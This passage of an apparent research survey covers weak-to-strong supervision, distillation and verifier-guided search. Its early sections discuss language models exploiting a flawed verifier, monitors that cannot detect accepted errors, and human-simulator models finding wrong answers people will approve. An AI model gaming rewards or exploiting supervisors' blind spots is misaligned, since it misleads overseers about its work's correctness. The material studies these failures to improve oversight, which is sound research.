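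Moya and colleagues trained a language model on a task where copying a hint in the prompt always earned the reward. The model had to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. The hint in each prompt had the right last two digits and the wrong earlier ones. They first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the verifier accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a verifier almost all the time, but it is poor evidence of how often this will happen, because the trick was so easy and so common from the start.

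### What the verifier's record can't provide

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on catching accepted errors by studying the training run. They consider a complete record of the run, with every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters and gradients. This record contains no information about correctness beyond the verdicts.

The first limit is on detecting a verifier's errors from the training record. Suppose the same verifier is used in two worlds, and every response it accepts is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verdicts, so with the same random choices, the responses, rewards and updates are the same in both worlds. An alarm based on the record must then go off in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

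Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong isn't enough to identify which ones. Suppose some are right and others are wrong. Reversing which are which would still leave errors among them and produce the same record. Any guess about a particular response would be right in one case and wrong in the other, so no method can guarantee an error rate below 50% from the record alone.

The same swap shows that control cannot be guaranteed. Suppose a developer uses the record to adjust the policy's updates, aiming to make accepted errors less likely but not correct responses. Because the accepted errors in one world are the correct responses in the other, an adjustment that achieves this aim in the first world must make correct responses less likely in the second.

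This limit also applies to the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty restricts how much damage training can do. If the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between the two models' output probabilities, is 0.02, the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference model's by at most 10 percentage points. But the penalty doesn't determine whether training raises or lowers that probability.

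The results follow almost directly from the truth playing no part in training. They concern guarantees that hold for every possible assignment of right and wrong, so a monitor can still work well on a particular task if it uses knowledge about that task. For example, someone who knows arithmetic can reread an accepted solution and find the mistake, because that knowledge rules out any assignment in which the solution is correct.

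Under weak supervision, therefore, asking the same judge more often or watching its reward curve more closely can't replace information from another source. Moya and colleagues get that information from audits that reveal whether some of the accepted responses are correct. But reliable audits may be hard to get when a policy is more capable than all of its supervisors.

### Telling the two failures apart in data

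In an experiment with a hidden answer key, imitation and exploitation leave different evidence.

Researchers can measure imitation by counting how often the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on held-out questions that the supervisor got wrong. This rate needs a baseline, such as the same model's rate before training, because two models can make the same mistake independently. If the student matches the supervisor's wrong answer on 45% of these questions but already did so on 40% before training, imitation explains only a small part of the agreement. The measure is most informative for questions with many possible answers, because on a yes-or-no question any wrong answer matches the supervisor's.

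When a policy exploits a frozen judge's errors, the judge accepts a growing share of the policy's wrong answers. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, this share approached 100% when the policy could trigger the error and stayed constant by design when errors were random.

As a policy improves, it makes most of its remaining mistakes on harder problems, which the judge may also be worse at grading. The judge could therefore accept a larger share of the policy's wrong answers even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit it. Training a second policy on correct rewards helps to separate these explanations. If the same judge also accepts a larger share of that policy's wrong answers as it improves, harder problems are a likely cause. If the share rises only for the policy trained on the judge's rewards, that policy has probably learned to exploit the judge. Comparing wrong answers to the same problems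 makes the test stronger.

The two measures can also rise together. Suppose a judge solves each problem itself and accepts answers that match its own. When the judge's solution is wrong, it rewards the policy for giving the same wrong answer. The policy will then agree with the judge's mistakes more often, as an imitator would, but because it was rewarded for doing so. Agreement with the supervisor therefore doesn't rule out exploitation.

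The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how much harm exploitation has done. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct verifier at one in ten steps, the runs that had leveled off recovered most of their lost accuracy. The flawed verifier still came to accept nearly every wrong answer, because the policy had combined the trigger with correct reasoning. Researchers therefore have to report true accuracy alongside the acceptance rate.

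### Would perfect imitation be good enough?

Some readers of the original experiment have objected to treating imitation as a failure. It might seem good for a superhuman model to learn human preferences exactly as people expressed them, and more dangerous for it to replace them with preferences it considered more correct.

People's judgments of particular answers can differ from what they want. Someone who wants a program with no security holes may still approve one with a hole they didn't notice. A model that imitates the approval will reproduce the oversight. To give the person what they want, the model has to depart from their judgment in that case.

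A human simulator is a model that answers by predicting what people will believe or approve. On questions that people can judge correctly, it behaves like a model that tries to give true answers, so their feedback can't distinguish the two. The models differ only where people are wrong. A human simulator would copy people's mistakes under supervised training, while under reinforcement learning its ability to predict people could help it find wrong answers that they will accept. Experiments with a small model as supervisor may understate this risk because of the imitation saliency problem that Burns and colleagues describe.

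The second part of the objection is that if people truly couldn't judge a model's actions, they would notice they were guessing and stop giving that kind of feedback. They could instead tell the model in general terms what they want, and rely on it to understand. This is a reasonable alternative, and one reason a weak-to-strong experiment needs a baseline that uses only a good prompt. But people don't always know when they are guessing. A confident supervisor with a consistent blind spot will keep giving feedback, and a policy can learn to exploit the errors in it. Developers who give a general instruction also still need a way to check whether the model has followed it.

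## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's reasoning

A student trained on a weak model's written solutions sees how its supervisor reached each answer, including any steps that went wrong.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 supervisor and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 student. On competition problems from MATH, the supervisor scored 23.8%, the student 27.2% and the ceiling 33.2%, a PGR of about 36%. On the easier GSM8K problems, the scores were 74.8%, 75.2% and 80.4%, a PGR of only 7%. The student solved only 17 more of the 500 MATH problems than the supervisor and about 5 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, so chance could explain either gain. A pair of DeepSeek models gave clearer results. On GSM8K, the supervisor scored 48.4%, the student 62.4% and the ceiling 75.7%,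 a PGR of 51%.

Shi and colleagues also tried leaving out the reasoning, so that the student learned from final answers alone. On GSM8K the supervisor then scored 14.6%, the student 13.6% and the ceiling 30.9%. Shi and colleagues conclude that students do worse than their teachers without written reasoning, but a one-point drop is better evidence that the gain disappeared than that training did harm. They say the same of MATH, but their table repeats GSM8K's supervisor and ceiling scores in the MATH rows and gives a PGR that doesn't follow from them, so those figures are unusable. (The caption also names the DeepSeek models, while the scores with reasoning match the Llama 3 runs.)

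Written steps may let the student check the work and learn how to break a problem down. However, a model that has to answer immediately has no room to calculate, which is why even the ceiling fell from 80% to 31%. The comparison doesn't show whether the student needs the supervisor's particular steps or just the habit of writing steps.

### Filtering solutions without an answer key

If the student learns from everything the supervisor writes, it also learns from the wrong solutions. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, looked for a way to remove these without knowing the correct answers. Their student was Llama 2 70B, and their supervisors were three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The procedure has two stages, one for learning from solutions that are probably right and one for learning from contrasts:

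1. They fine-tune the weak model on reference solutions to half of the problems, then have it solve the other half.
2. The strong model solves the same problems, with four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt as examples.
3. They keep the problems on which the two final answers agree, and fine-tune the strong model on the solutions.
4. The improved strong model solves the problems again several times. Its confidence in each answer determines which solutions count as probably right and which as probably wrong.
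5. Preference optimization then trains the model to make the first kind more probable than the second.

In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model overlooked the word "twice" and answered 15, while the strong model answered 25. Training on this pair teaches the student to avoid this mistake, which plain fine-tuning would have taught it to copy. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) also finds a weak model useful as a contrast, but pairs it with a teacher stronger than the student.

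With the 2-billion-parameter supervisor, the first stage beat fine-tuning on all the weak solutions by 27 points on GSM8K, and the second stage added another 8.5 points. On the hardest MATH problems, the student beat the strong ceiling.

Agreement is a useful filter because two models rarely reach the same wrong answer to an open-ended problem by accident. The filter fails when the models share a misconception, and the examples in the strong model's prompt could make its mistakes more like the weak model's.

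Shi and colleagues filtered by the supervisor's consistency instead. The weak model solved each problem ten times, and they kept a problem only if its most common answer appeared often enough. With a threshold of 70%, the Llama 3 student's MATH score rose from 27.2% to 34.4%. When they required all ten answers to agree, the score fell to 22.6%, below the supervisor's. Strict filtering leaves mostly easy problems. As the threshold rose, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on MATH's five-level scale. They then had the fine-tuned student answer the discarded problems and added back its most consistent answers to recover some of the harder problems, which raised the best score to 35.2%.

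The right threshold is hard to find without an answer key. For the DeepSeek student on MATH, the best first-stage threshold was 30%, and a threshold of 70% did slightly worse than no filtering. The headline results use whichever threshold scored highest on the test problems, which inflates them. On a larger set of about 5,000 problems, the best DeepSeek run's PGR fell from 120% to 99%.

The "ceiling" here is the performance of the strong model fine-tuned on the dataset's reference solutions. A student can exceed it, giving a PGR above 100%, perhaps because students learn more from solutions that a language model wrote.

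### Long traces from small reasoners

Yuan and colleagues used teachers that had already learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Each teacher wrote one solution, or trace, for each of a set of harder MATH problems, and the student trained on these for five epochs. Yuan and colleagues compared keeping all the traces, only those with a correct final answer, and only those with an incorrect one. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science (GPQA):

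| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Untrained student | All traces | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 14B | 7B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 32B | 14B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

The first row has the most striking result: the teacher and student started with equal accuracy, and the student gained 15 to 20 points, or 13 when trained only on incorrect traces. In the other two rows, the teacher was smaller than the student but far more accurate, because only the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning. The 14B student gained 14 points from the unfiltered traces but didn't beat its teacher.

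For the 7B student, training on correct traces took one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning and gave a slightly higher average score. It scored 79.0% on MATH, close to the 80.2% from reinforcement learning, and 62.5% on AMC against 57.5%, a difference of two problems out of 40. The time saving depends on having a suitable teacher, and the teachers used here were already available from another project's reinforcement learning runs.

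Filtering mattered most with the weakest teacher, the 0.5B model whose unfiltered traces made the 7B student worse on MATH. Its correct traces raised the student's score from 60.2% to 69.2%.

### Why imitation pulls the student toward its teacher

Fine-tuning favors a copy of the weak model because of the loss it minimizes. Averaged over many solutions, this loss splits into two parts:

loss = entropy of the teacher + KL(teacher ‖ student)

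The first part measures how varied the teacher's solutions are, which the student can't change. The second is the KL divergence from the teacher to the student, which is zero only when the student produces every solution exactly as often as the teacher. *Alice* (2025) argues that passively learning from a weak teacher's demonstrations keeps students from using their own knowledge.

*Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation* (2025) proposes EVE, a method in which the strong student, rather than the weak teacher, writes the demonstrations, and the teacher only evaluates them. The paper argues that ordinary weak supervision implicitly keeps the student close to the teacher's policy, and that EVE instead keeps the student close to its own original policy.

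The standard formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows why this matters:

trained policy ∝ reference policy × exp(evaluation / β)

β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose the weak model solves a problem 30% of the time and the strong model 60%, and the evaluation triples the odds of a correct answer. The trained policy is then right 82% of the time if the strong model is the reference, but only 56% of the time if the weak model is, which is less often than the strong model was before training.

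The paper reports that EVE does better than existing weak-to-strong methods and is more robust to unreliable feedback than plain fine-tuning. But EVE still needs good evaluations. If the teacher prefers the wrong answer and divides the odds of the correct one by three, the strong model's accuracy falls from 60% to 33%. Using evaluations instead of demonstrations makes the strong model less likely to copy the teacher, but it also brings in the main problem of reinforcement learning with noisy rewards.

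### Transferring what reinforcement learning changed

In on-policy distillation, the student also writes its own solutions. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the teacher supplies its probabilities for what should come next, and the student learns to match them. This gives much more detailed feedback than a single score per solution, but it still trains the student to imitate the teacher, which can make a stronger student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, a 7B student that started at 56.7% on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, fell to about 50% after training to match a 1.5B teacher that scored 51.3%.

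The same small model had scored only 28.5% before its reinforcement learning. To transfer only this improvement, Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD) compares the small model before and after reinforcement learning, and rewards each token the student considers by the change in its probability:

reward for a token = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

If reinforcement learning raised a token's probability in the small model from 10% to 20%, the reward for that token is about +0.69. If it lowered another token's probability from 80% to 60%, the reward is about −0.29. The second token is still the small model's most likely choice, so ordinary distillation could push the student toward it, while Direct-OPD pushes the student away from it.

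The justification uses the same formula as before. If reinforcement learning reaches its optimum, the log of the ratio between the trained and original policies equals the reward, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. The two versions of the small model therefore store the reward that trained it. In the ideal case, using this reward on the student gives:

new student ∝ original student × (small model after / small model before)^(1/α)

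where α is the penalty for moving away from the original student. Suppose reinforcement learning took the small model from 20% to 40% correct on a problem that the student solves 60% of the time. Ordinary distillation aims for 40%. With α at 1, Direct-OPD doubles the weight of correct answers and multiplies that of wrong ones by 0.75, which takes the student to 80%.

In the experiments, the 7B student reached 63.1%. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 48.3% to 58.3%, and Qwen3-4B, which already scored well above the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The transfer took about 4 hours on 8 GPUs, not counting the small model's reinforcement learning. In the paper's comparison, that training took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, against 320 hours for the same number of steps on the 7B model. The full method used less compute than training the 7B model directly and gave the 7B model a higher score.

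This stored reward has its own errors. The student can start producing text to which both versions of the small model assign low probability, where the ratio between the two probabilities is large but meaningless. A higher reward didn't reliably mean higher accuracy, and the best penalty strength depended on the pair of models. Training one student on 6,000-token responses moved it further in the teacher's direction than training it on 2,000-token responses, but its accuracy was lower (45.6% against 48.8%).

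Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Waypoint-OPD*, compared the methods on larger students, with a 4B teacher that reinforcement learning had taken from 24.8% to 56.1% on seven math benchmarks:

| Student | Before training | Ordinary distillation | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| 14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| 30B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |

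Waypoint-OPD adds a third version of the teacher, saved halfway through its training, and ignores changes that reversed direction between the first half and the second. The 8B student did worse when Hou and colleagues randomly shuffled the decisions about what to ignore among positions in the text, so it matters which changes the method ignores.

Direct-OPD beat ordinary distillation for all three students, but ordinary distillation alone produced most of the gain. The students began about 30 points below the trained teacher, so they had plenty to gain from copying it. Only the 14B student ended above the teacher with Direct-OPD. The comparison doesn't include students trained directly with reinforcement learning, so it gives no ceiling for their performance.

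Other methods use small models only to supply a direction of change. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the difference between two weak models of unequal ability and adds it to the student's base model. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* argues that even a change in policy can limit the student, because it contains only the improvements that the small model made. Its method trains the student with a verifier and amplifies the part of each update that lies along the small model's direction of change, whether the update agrees with that direction or opposes it. A zero update stays zero, so the small model can speed up learning without adding a target of its own. Students reached the teacher's level with 33–67% fewer updates than with GRPO alone.

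### Content or format

A student trained on a weak model's solutions might improve because it learns mathematics from them. Or it might learn only to work step by step, check its work and state a final answer clearly, which would bring out reasoning it could already do. Burns and colleagues had raised the second possibility for classification, where weak labels might just make the task more salient to the student.

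Several of Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that format matters a lot. The 7B student gained about two-thirds as much from traces with wrong final answers as from traces with correct ones. On MATH, it scored 71.2% after training on traces from a 1.5B teacher that had been trained to reason, and 67.2% after training on traces from a 32B model that had not. Before training on any traces, the student scored 14% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the grader could read. Training on incorrect traces alone raised its score to 36%.

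But format can't explain everything. A trace with a wrong final answer may contain many correct steps, so a gain from incorrect traces doesn't show that content is irrelevant. With the 0.5B teacher, keeping only the correct traces turned an 8-point loss on MATH into a 9-point gain, though those traces may also have been better organized and probably covered easier problems. Most likely, much of the improvement comes from bringing out ability the stronger model already has, and wrong content can cancel that improvement.

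*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a mixture of the two in a mathematical model. The teacher supplies an easier, specialized skill, while the student keeps harder skills from its pretraining that the teacher never learned. Too much training on the teacher's data can make the student forget the harder skills.

The evidence for Direct-OPD also suggests that the gains come from habits of reasoning. Training on the first 2,000 tokens changed the student's behavior far beyond that point, and some students improved while their most probable tokens still overlapped relatively little with the teacher's. But the reported scores average over 32 sampled answers per problem, so sharpening could account for part of the gain. The paper rules out only extreme sharpening, by showing that the student's output doesn't collapse to a few near-certain choices.

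Four controls would help separate content from format:

- Train the student on its own solutions, written with a good prompt and filtered in the same way. A weak teacher adds content only if its traces do better than these. Yang and colleagues' student with four examples in its prompt is a partial version, and Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved on it.
- Corrupt the traces by changing numbers and operations while keeping their length and layout. If most of the gain survives, it came from format.
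- Find problems that the untrained student fails in, say, 100 attempts with a good prompt and lenient grading. New successes on these are hard to explain by format or sharpening.
- For Direct-OPD, transfer the change from a small model that received rewards only for correct formatting. Any gain beyond this control comes from the rewards for correct answers.

All of these comparisons need the same number of traces and the same mix of problems. Otherwise, differences caused by a filter that keeps fewer traces or easier problems could be mistaken for an effect of the traces' content.

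### Where correct answers enter

These methods differ in how much they rely on correct answers. The more a method relies on them, the less well the weak model represents a human who can't check the stronger model's work.

| Method | Use of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Fine-tuning the weak model on separate problems |
| Shi and colleagues | Choosing the best filtering threshold |
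| Yuan and colleagues, all traces | Reinforcement learning on the teacher |
| Yuan and colleagues, correct traces only | Reinforcement learning on the teacher, then filtering its traces |
| Direct-OPD | Reinforcement learning on the small model |
| On-Policy Reverse Distillation | Reinforcement learning on the small model and on the student |

The original design trains the supervisor on correct answers, because human supervisors have expertise too. But the supervisor should then label problems whose answers it hasn't seen. Yang and colleagues kept the two sets of problems separate. Yuan and colleagues followed the project that produced their teachers when choosing training problems, so the teachers may already have received correct rewards on many of the same problems. Selecting traces with an answer key departs further from this design, because it corrects the supervisor on the same problems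 it is supposed to supervise.

Direct-OPD never shows the student a correct answer, but the reward it transfers came from a verifier that could check the small model's work. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence that Direct-OPD can transfer a good reward from a small model to a larger one, but little evidence about what happens when the reward is poor. If the small model had learned to exploit its reward, the change in its probabilities would include the exploit, and Direct-OPD would reward the student for it. An experimenter could test this by training the small model against a verifier with a known flaw and measuring how often the student exploits the same flaw after the transfer.

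## Guiding a stronger model's search with a weaker verifier

A weak supervisor can also help a strong model without training it. The strong model writes many full or partial answers, and the supervisor chooses which to keep. Because the strong model's weights don't change, it can't learn the supervisor's mistakes. But the supervisor can still choose badly, and a larger search gives it more chances to pick a wrong answer that it rates highly.

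### Three ways to search

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that N independent attempts include at least one right answer is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Coverage usually grows more slowly than a model's average accuracy suggests, because some problems are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B solves MATH competition problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems. With far more attempts, coverage reaches 98%, but the most common answer is right only about 43% of the time. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on recognizing the right answer.

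In best-of-N sampling, the verifier scores N complete answers, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a strong verifier can find a correct answer even if the model rarely writes it, while a majority vote might miss it.

In resampling, the model writes answers until the verifier accepts one or the budget runs out, so the verifier only needs to output a yes or no for each answer.

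Step-level beam search uses the verifier before any answer is complete. The verifier is often a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe the procedure:

1. The generator writes K candidates for the first step.
2. The verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best b.
3. The generator writes K/b continuations of each one, which brings the total back to K.
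4. Scoring and continuing repeat until there are b complete solutions.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) runs beam search with four continuations per path and stops after 20 steps. Beam search saves the computation of finishing solutions that went wrong early, but it permanently discards a good path if the verifier gives it a low score.

### Weak-to-strong search

The verifier doesn't have to be a trained reward model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, guide a large model with two versions of a small one, from before and after it was tuned on preferences. They score text with the same kind of log-probability difference that Direct-OPD later used as a training reward:

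score = log(probability under the tuned small model) − log(probability under the untuned small model)

The search has three settings: the number of partial responses to keep (W), the number of continuations of each (K), and the length of each continuation in tokens (L).

1. Start with W copies of the prompt.
2. Have the large model write K continuations of L tokens for each partial response.
3. Score all W × K results with the two small models, counting the whole response so far.
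4. Keep the W highest-scoring results and continue until all of them are complete.
5. Return the complete response with the highest score.

If W is 1 and the continuations have no length limit, this is best-of-N sampling with N equal to K.

Many reward models can score only a complete response. Here the score is a sum over tokens, so the search can use the running total at any point. In theory, this total also measures how much the text so far has raised the expected final reward, assuming the tuned small model writes the rest. In practice it is only an approximation, because the large model writes the rest.

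The method needs only samples from the large model, so it works through an API and when the models split text into tokens differently. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The small models that guided them won only about 10% of the time. Best-of-N sampling with the same score gave little or no improvement over the large models, so applying the score while the response was still being written helped.

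GPT-4 Turbo also judged these comparisons, so the win rate measures one model's preferences. In a summarization test scored by a gold reward model instead, a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters improved models of up to 8 billion parameters almost as much as direct fine-tuning did. *Weak-to-Strong Search* didn't test reasoning or programming, where the small models might prefer a wrong answer. It also warns that a more intensive search can over-optimize the score.

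### Evaluators trained on easy problems

People may be able to grade easy work reliably but not hard work. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model trained on easy problems can judge solutions to hard ones. They trained generators and reward models on MATH problems from levels 1 to 3, then tested them on all five levels. The models were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematics model.

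The main method was weighted voting, which adds up the reward model's scores for all solutions that reach the same final answer. It beat majority voting, by a larger margin on hard problems. The 7B reward model also improved the 34B generator's results, which is the weak-to-strong case. The best 34B result was 52.5% on a 500-problem test, using 1,024 solutions per problem. Majority voting had reached 46.0% with 256 solutions, but the comparison is imperfect because the sample sizes differ.

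The approach also worked for programming. Using a reward model trained on introductory problems to choose the best of 16 programs raised a 34B model's score on interview-level problems from 6.0% to 10.7%. But best-of-N did worse than weighted voting on mathematics, and Sun and colleagues suspect that it over-optimized the reward model's scores.

They also used the process reward model in reinforcement learning. These are the scores of a 7B model trained with PPO:

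| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding correct final answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Or reinforcement learning on all problems, adding the process reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that the 34.0% score beat the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. The test has about 260 hard problems, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on them is only about three more correct answers. With a different set of training data, the gain on hard problems was about seven answers. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint using a validation set that included hard problems, so the correct answers to those problems influenced the result. The evidence that evaluators trained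 on easy problems can re-rank solutions to hard ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can train a model to solve them.

Later work found that these evaluators can hurt results when they guide a search step by step. Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling by coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. On level 5 problems, beam search with one of their verifiers had 7.0 points higher coverage than repeated sampling with one solution, but 23.9 points lower coverage with 32 solutions. When they left level 5 problems out of training, the gain shrank to 1.2 points and the loss grew to 32.8 points.

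The loss came mostly from discarding good partial solutions. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches analyzed, the generator had produced a partial solution that could lead to the right answer, but the verifier ranked it too low for the search to keep it. A small error rate adds up over many steps. If a search has a 95% chance of keeping a good partial solution at each step, it has only a 60% chance of keeping one through ten steps.

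Beam search had lower coverage than repeated sampling, even though it generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept. But coverage favors repeated sampling because it ignores the problem of picking the right answer from the 32 solutions. The verifiers also started from the same 7B models as the generators, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when the verifier is much weaker than the generator.

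### How accurate are accepted answers?

When the verifier only accepts or rejects complete answers, three numbers determine how far to trust the ones it accepts. Let p be the generator's accuracy, t the true positive rate (the share of right answers that the verifier accepts) and f the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). Of all the answers the generator writes, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. Therefore:

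accuracy of accepted answers = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

It is often easier to think in odds:

odds that an accepted answer is right = [p / (1 − p)] × (t / f)

The generator sets the starting odds that an answer is correct, and the verifier multiplies those odds by t/f. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, so drawing more samples on a given problem can't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

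More sampling does make it likelier that the verifier accepts something. If s is the chance that it accepts any one answer, the chance of finding and returning a right answer within N attempts is:

success = accuracy of accepted answers × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Iyengar proves this for a random choice among the accepted answers, and it also holds for taking the first accepted one. Suppose the generator is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Success is 20% with one attempt, 56% with up to four and 82% with up to 16, and no number of attempts can raise it above 83%.

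This limit is the main argument of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). If a strong model's first answer is correct more often than the answers the verifier accepts from a weak model, the weak model can't catch up by resampling, however many samples it draws. Wrongful rejections matter less than wrongful acceptances because the generator can try again, unless the verifier rejects every correct answer the generator writes.

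### Are a stronger model's errors harder to catch?

Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifiers miss more of the errors made by stronger models. The two papers measure different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

Stroebl and colleagues studied short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. They then measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. This share was lower for stronger models.

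*Variation in Verification* measures how often models accept wrong answers when grading. It had 15 models grade one another's answers, and compared generators on problems that all of them had answered wrongly at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes, while strong models were more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

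The formula shows how both findings can be true. Assume that the verifier accepts every right answer:

| Generator's accuracy | Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Accepted answers that are wrong | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 17% | 83% |
| 60% | 25% | 14% | 86% |
| 60% | 5% | 3% | 97% |

The verifier accepts 25% of the stronger generator's wrong answers and 5% of the weaker generator's. The stronger generator's accepted answers are still slightly more accurate because it makes fewer mistakes. If its mistakes were as easy to catch as the weaker generator's, 97% of its accepted answers would be correct, so the harder-to-catch mistakes cancel most of the benefit of using the stronger generator. They would cancel all of it if the verifier accepted 30% of them, and above 30% the stronger generator's accepted answers would be less accurate than the weaker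 generator's.

Iyengar found the second pattern in Stroebl and colleagues' data. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' finding, but their main result concerns a different measure, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve.

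For verifiers that give scores, setting a separate threshold for each generator can remove this effect. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from an 8B and a 70B Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about as many as expected by chance. But setting these thresholds requires knowing which answers are right, which a weak supervisor may not know.

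A better verifier doesn't always help much. *Variation in Verification* compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. With strong generators, filtering with either one raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, and the difference between the two verifiers was small. Weak and medium generators gained the most. On one set of math problems, filtering with GPT-4o reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Problem difficulty mainly affected how often verifiers accepted right answers. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves for comparison, and on hard problems they sometimes rejected a right answer because their own solution was wrong.

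These results make it harder to judge weak-to-strong search from a pilot experiment with a weaker generator. The experimenter has to measure the verifier's error rates again on the stronger model's answers, and report both the accuracy of accepted answers and the false positive rate.

### How search exploits errors without training

In reinforcement learning, errors that the verifier accepts can spread because each update makes the model more likely to produce them. Search can return many more of these errors even though the model writes them no more often. This happens when the search samples enough answers to include such an error and the verifier scores it highest.

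Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and a verifier sorts its answers into three score levels. The percentages are shares of all its answers:

| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% |
| High | 30% | 8% |
| Highest | 0% | 2% |

The last row is a trick that the verifier rates above any genuine solution. Best-of-N picks an answer from the highest level present and breaks ties at random. Its accuracy is:

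| Number of samples | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 65% | 66% | 57% | 22% |

Drawing a few samples helps because the search usually finds a correct answer with a high score. With 64 samples, there is a 73% chance that at least one uses the trick, and an answer that uses it is always selected. The average score keeps rising as samples are added. Iyengar proves that, in general, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches that of the very highest-scoring answers as N grows. A verifier that is good on average can therefore still be a poor choice for a large search if its worst mistakes are among the answers it scores highest.

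Best-of-N can amplify an error by at most a factor of N, because it can return a certain kind of answer only if one of the N samples is of that kind. With 16 samples, a trick that the generator uses 2% of the time can therefore be selected at most 32% of the time (in the example, it is selected 28% of the time). Best-of-N doesn't change the generator, which still uses the trick 2% of the time on the next problem. Training has no fixed limit on this amplification, since each update can build on the last.

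Real verifiers also vary in how well they rank the best answers. In Iyengar's analysis, using one score that combined many weak verifiers to select answers gave the right answer to 86–93% of MATH problems, compared with about 81% for language-model judges. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the same score gave only about 43% accuracy, lower than that of a single call to a judge.

### When another attempt does more harm than good

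Resampling until the verifier accepts an answer involves no ranking to exploit, but answers accepted on later attempts are still less reliable when problems differ in difficulty. The model solves most easy problems early, so a string of rejections suggests that the current problem is hard and that the next accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with numbers based on Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves 58% of the tasks with probability 0.87 and the rest with probability 0.13. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. If the verifier has rejected every earlier attempt, the next one has these chances:

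| Attempt | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accuracy if accepted |
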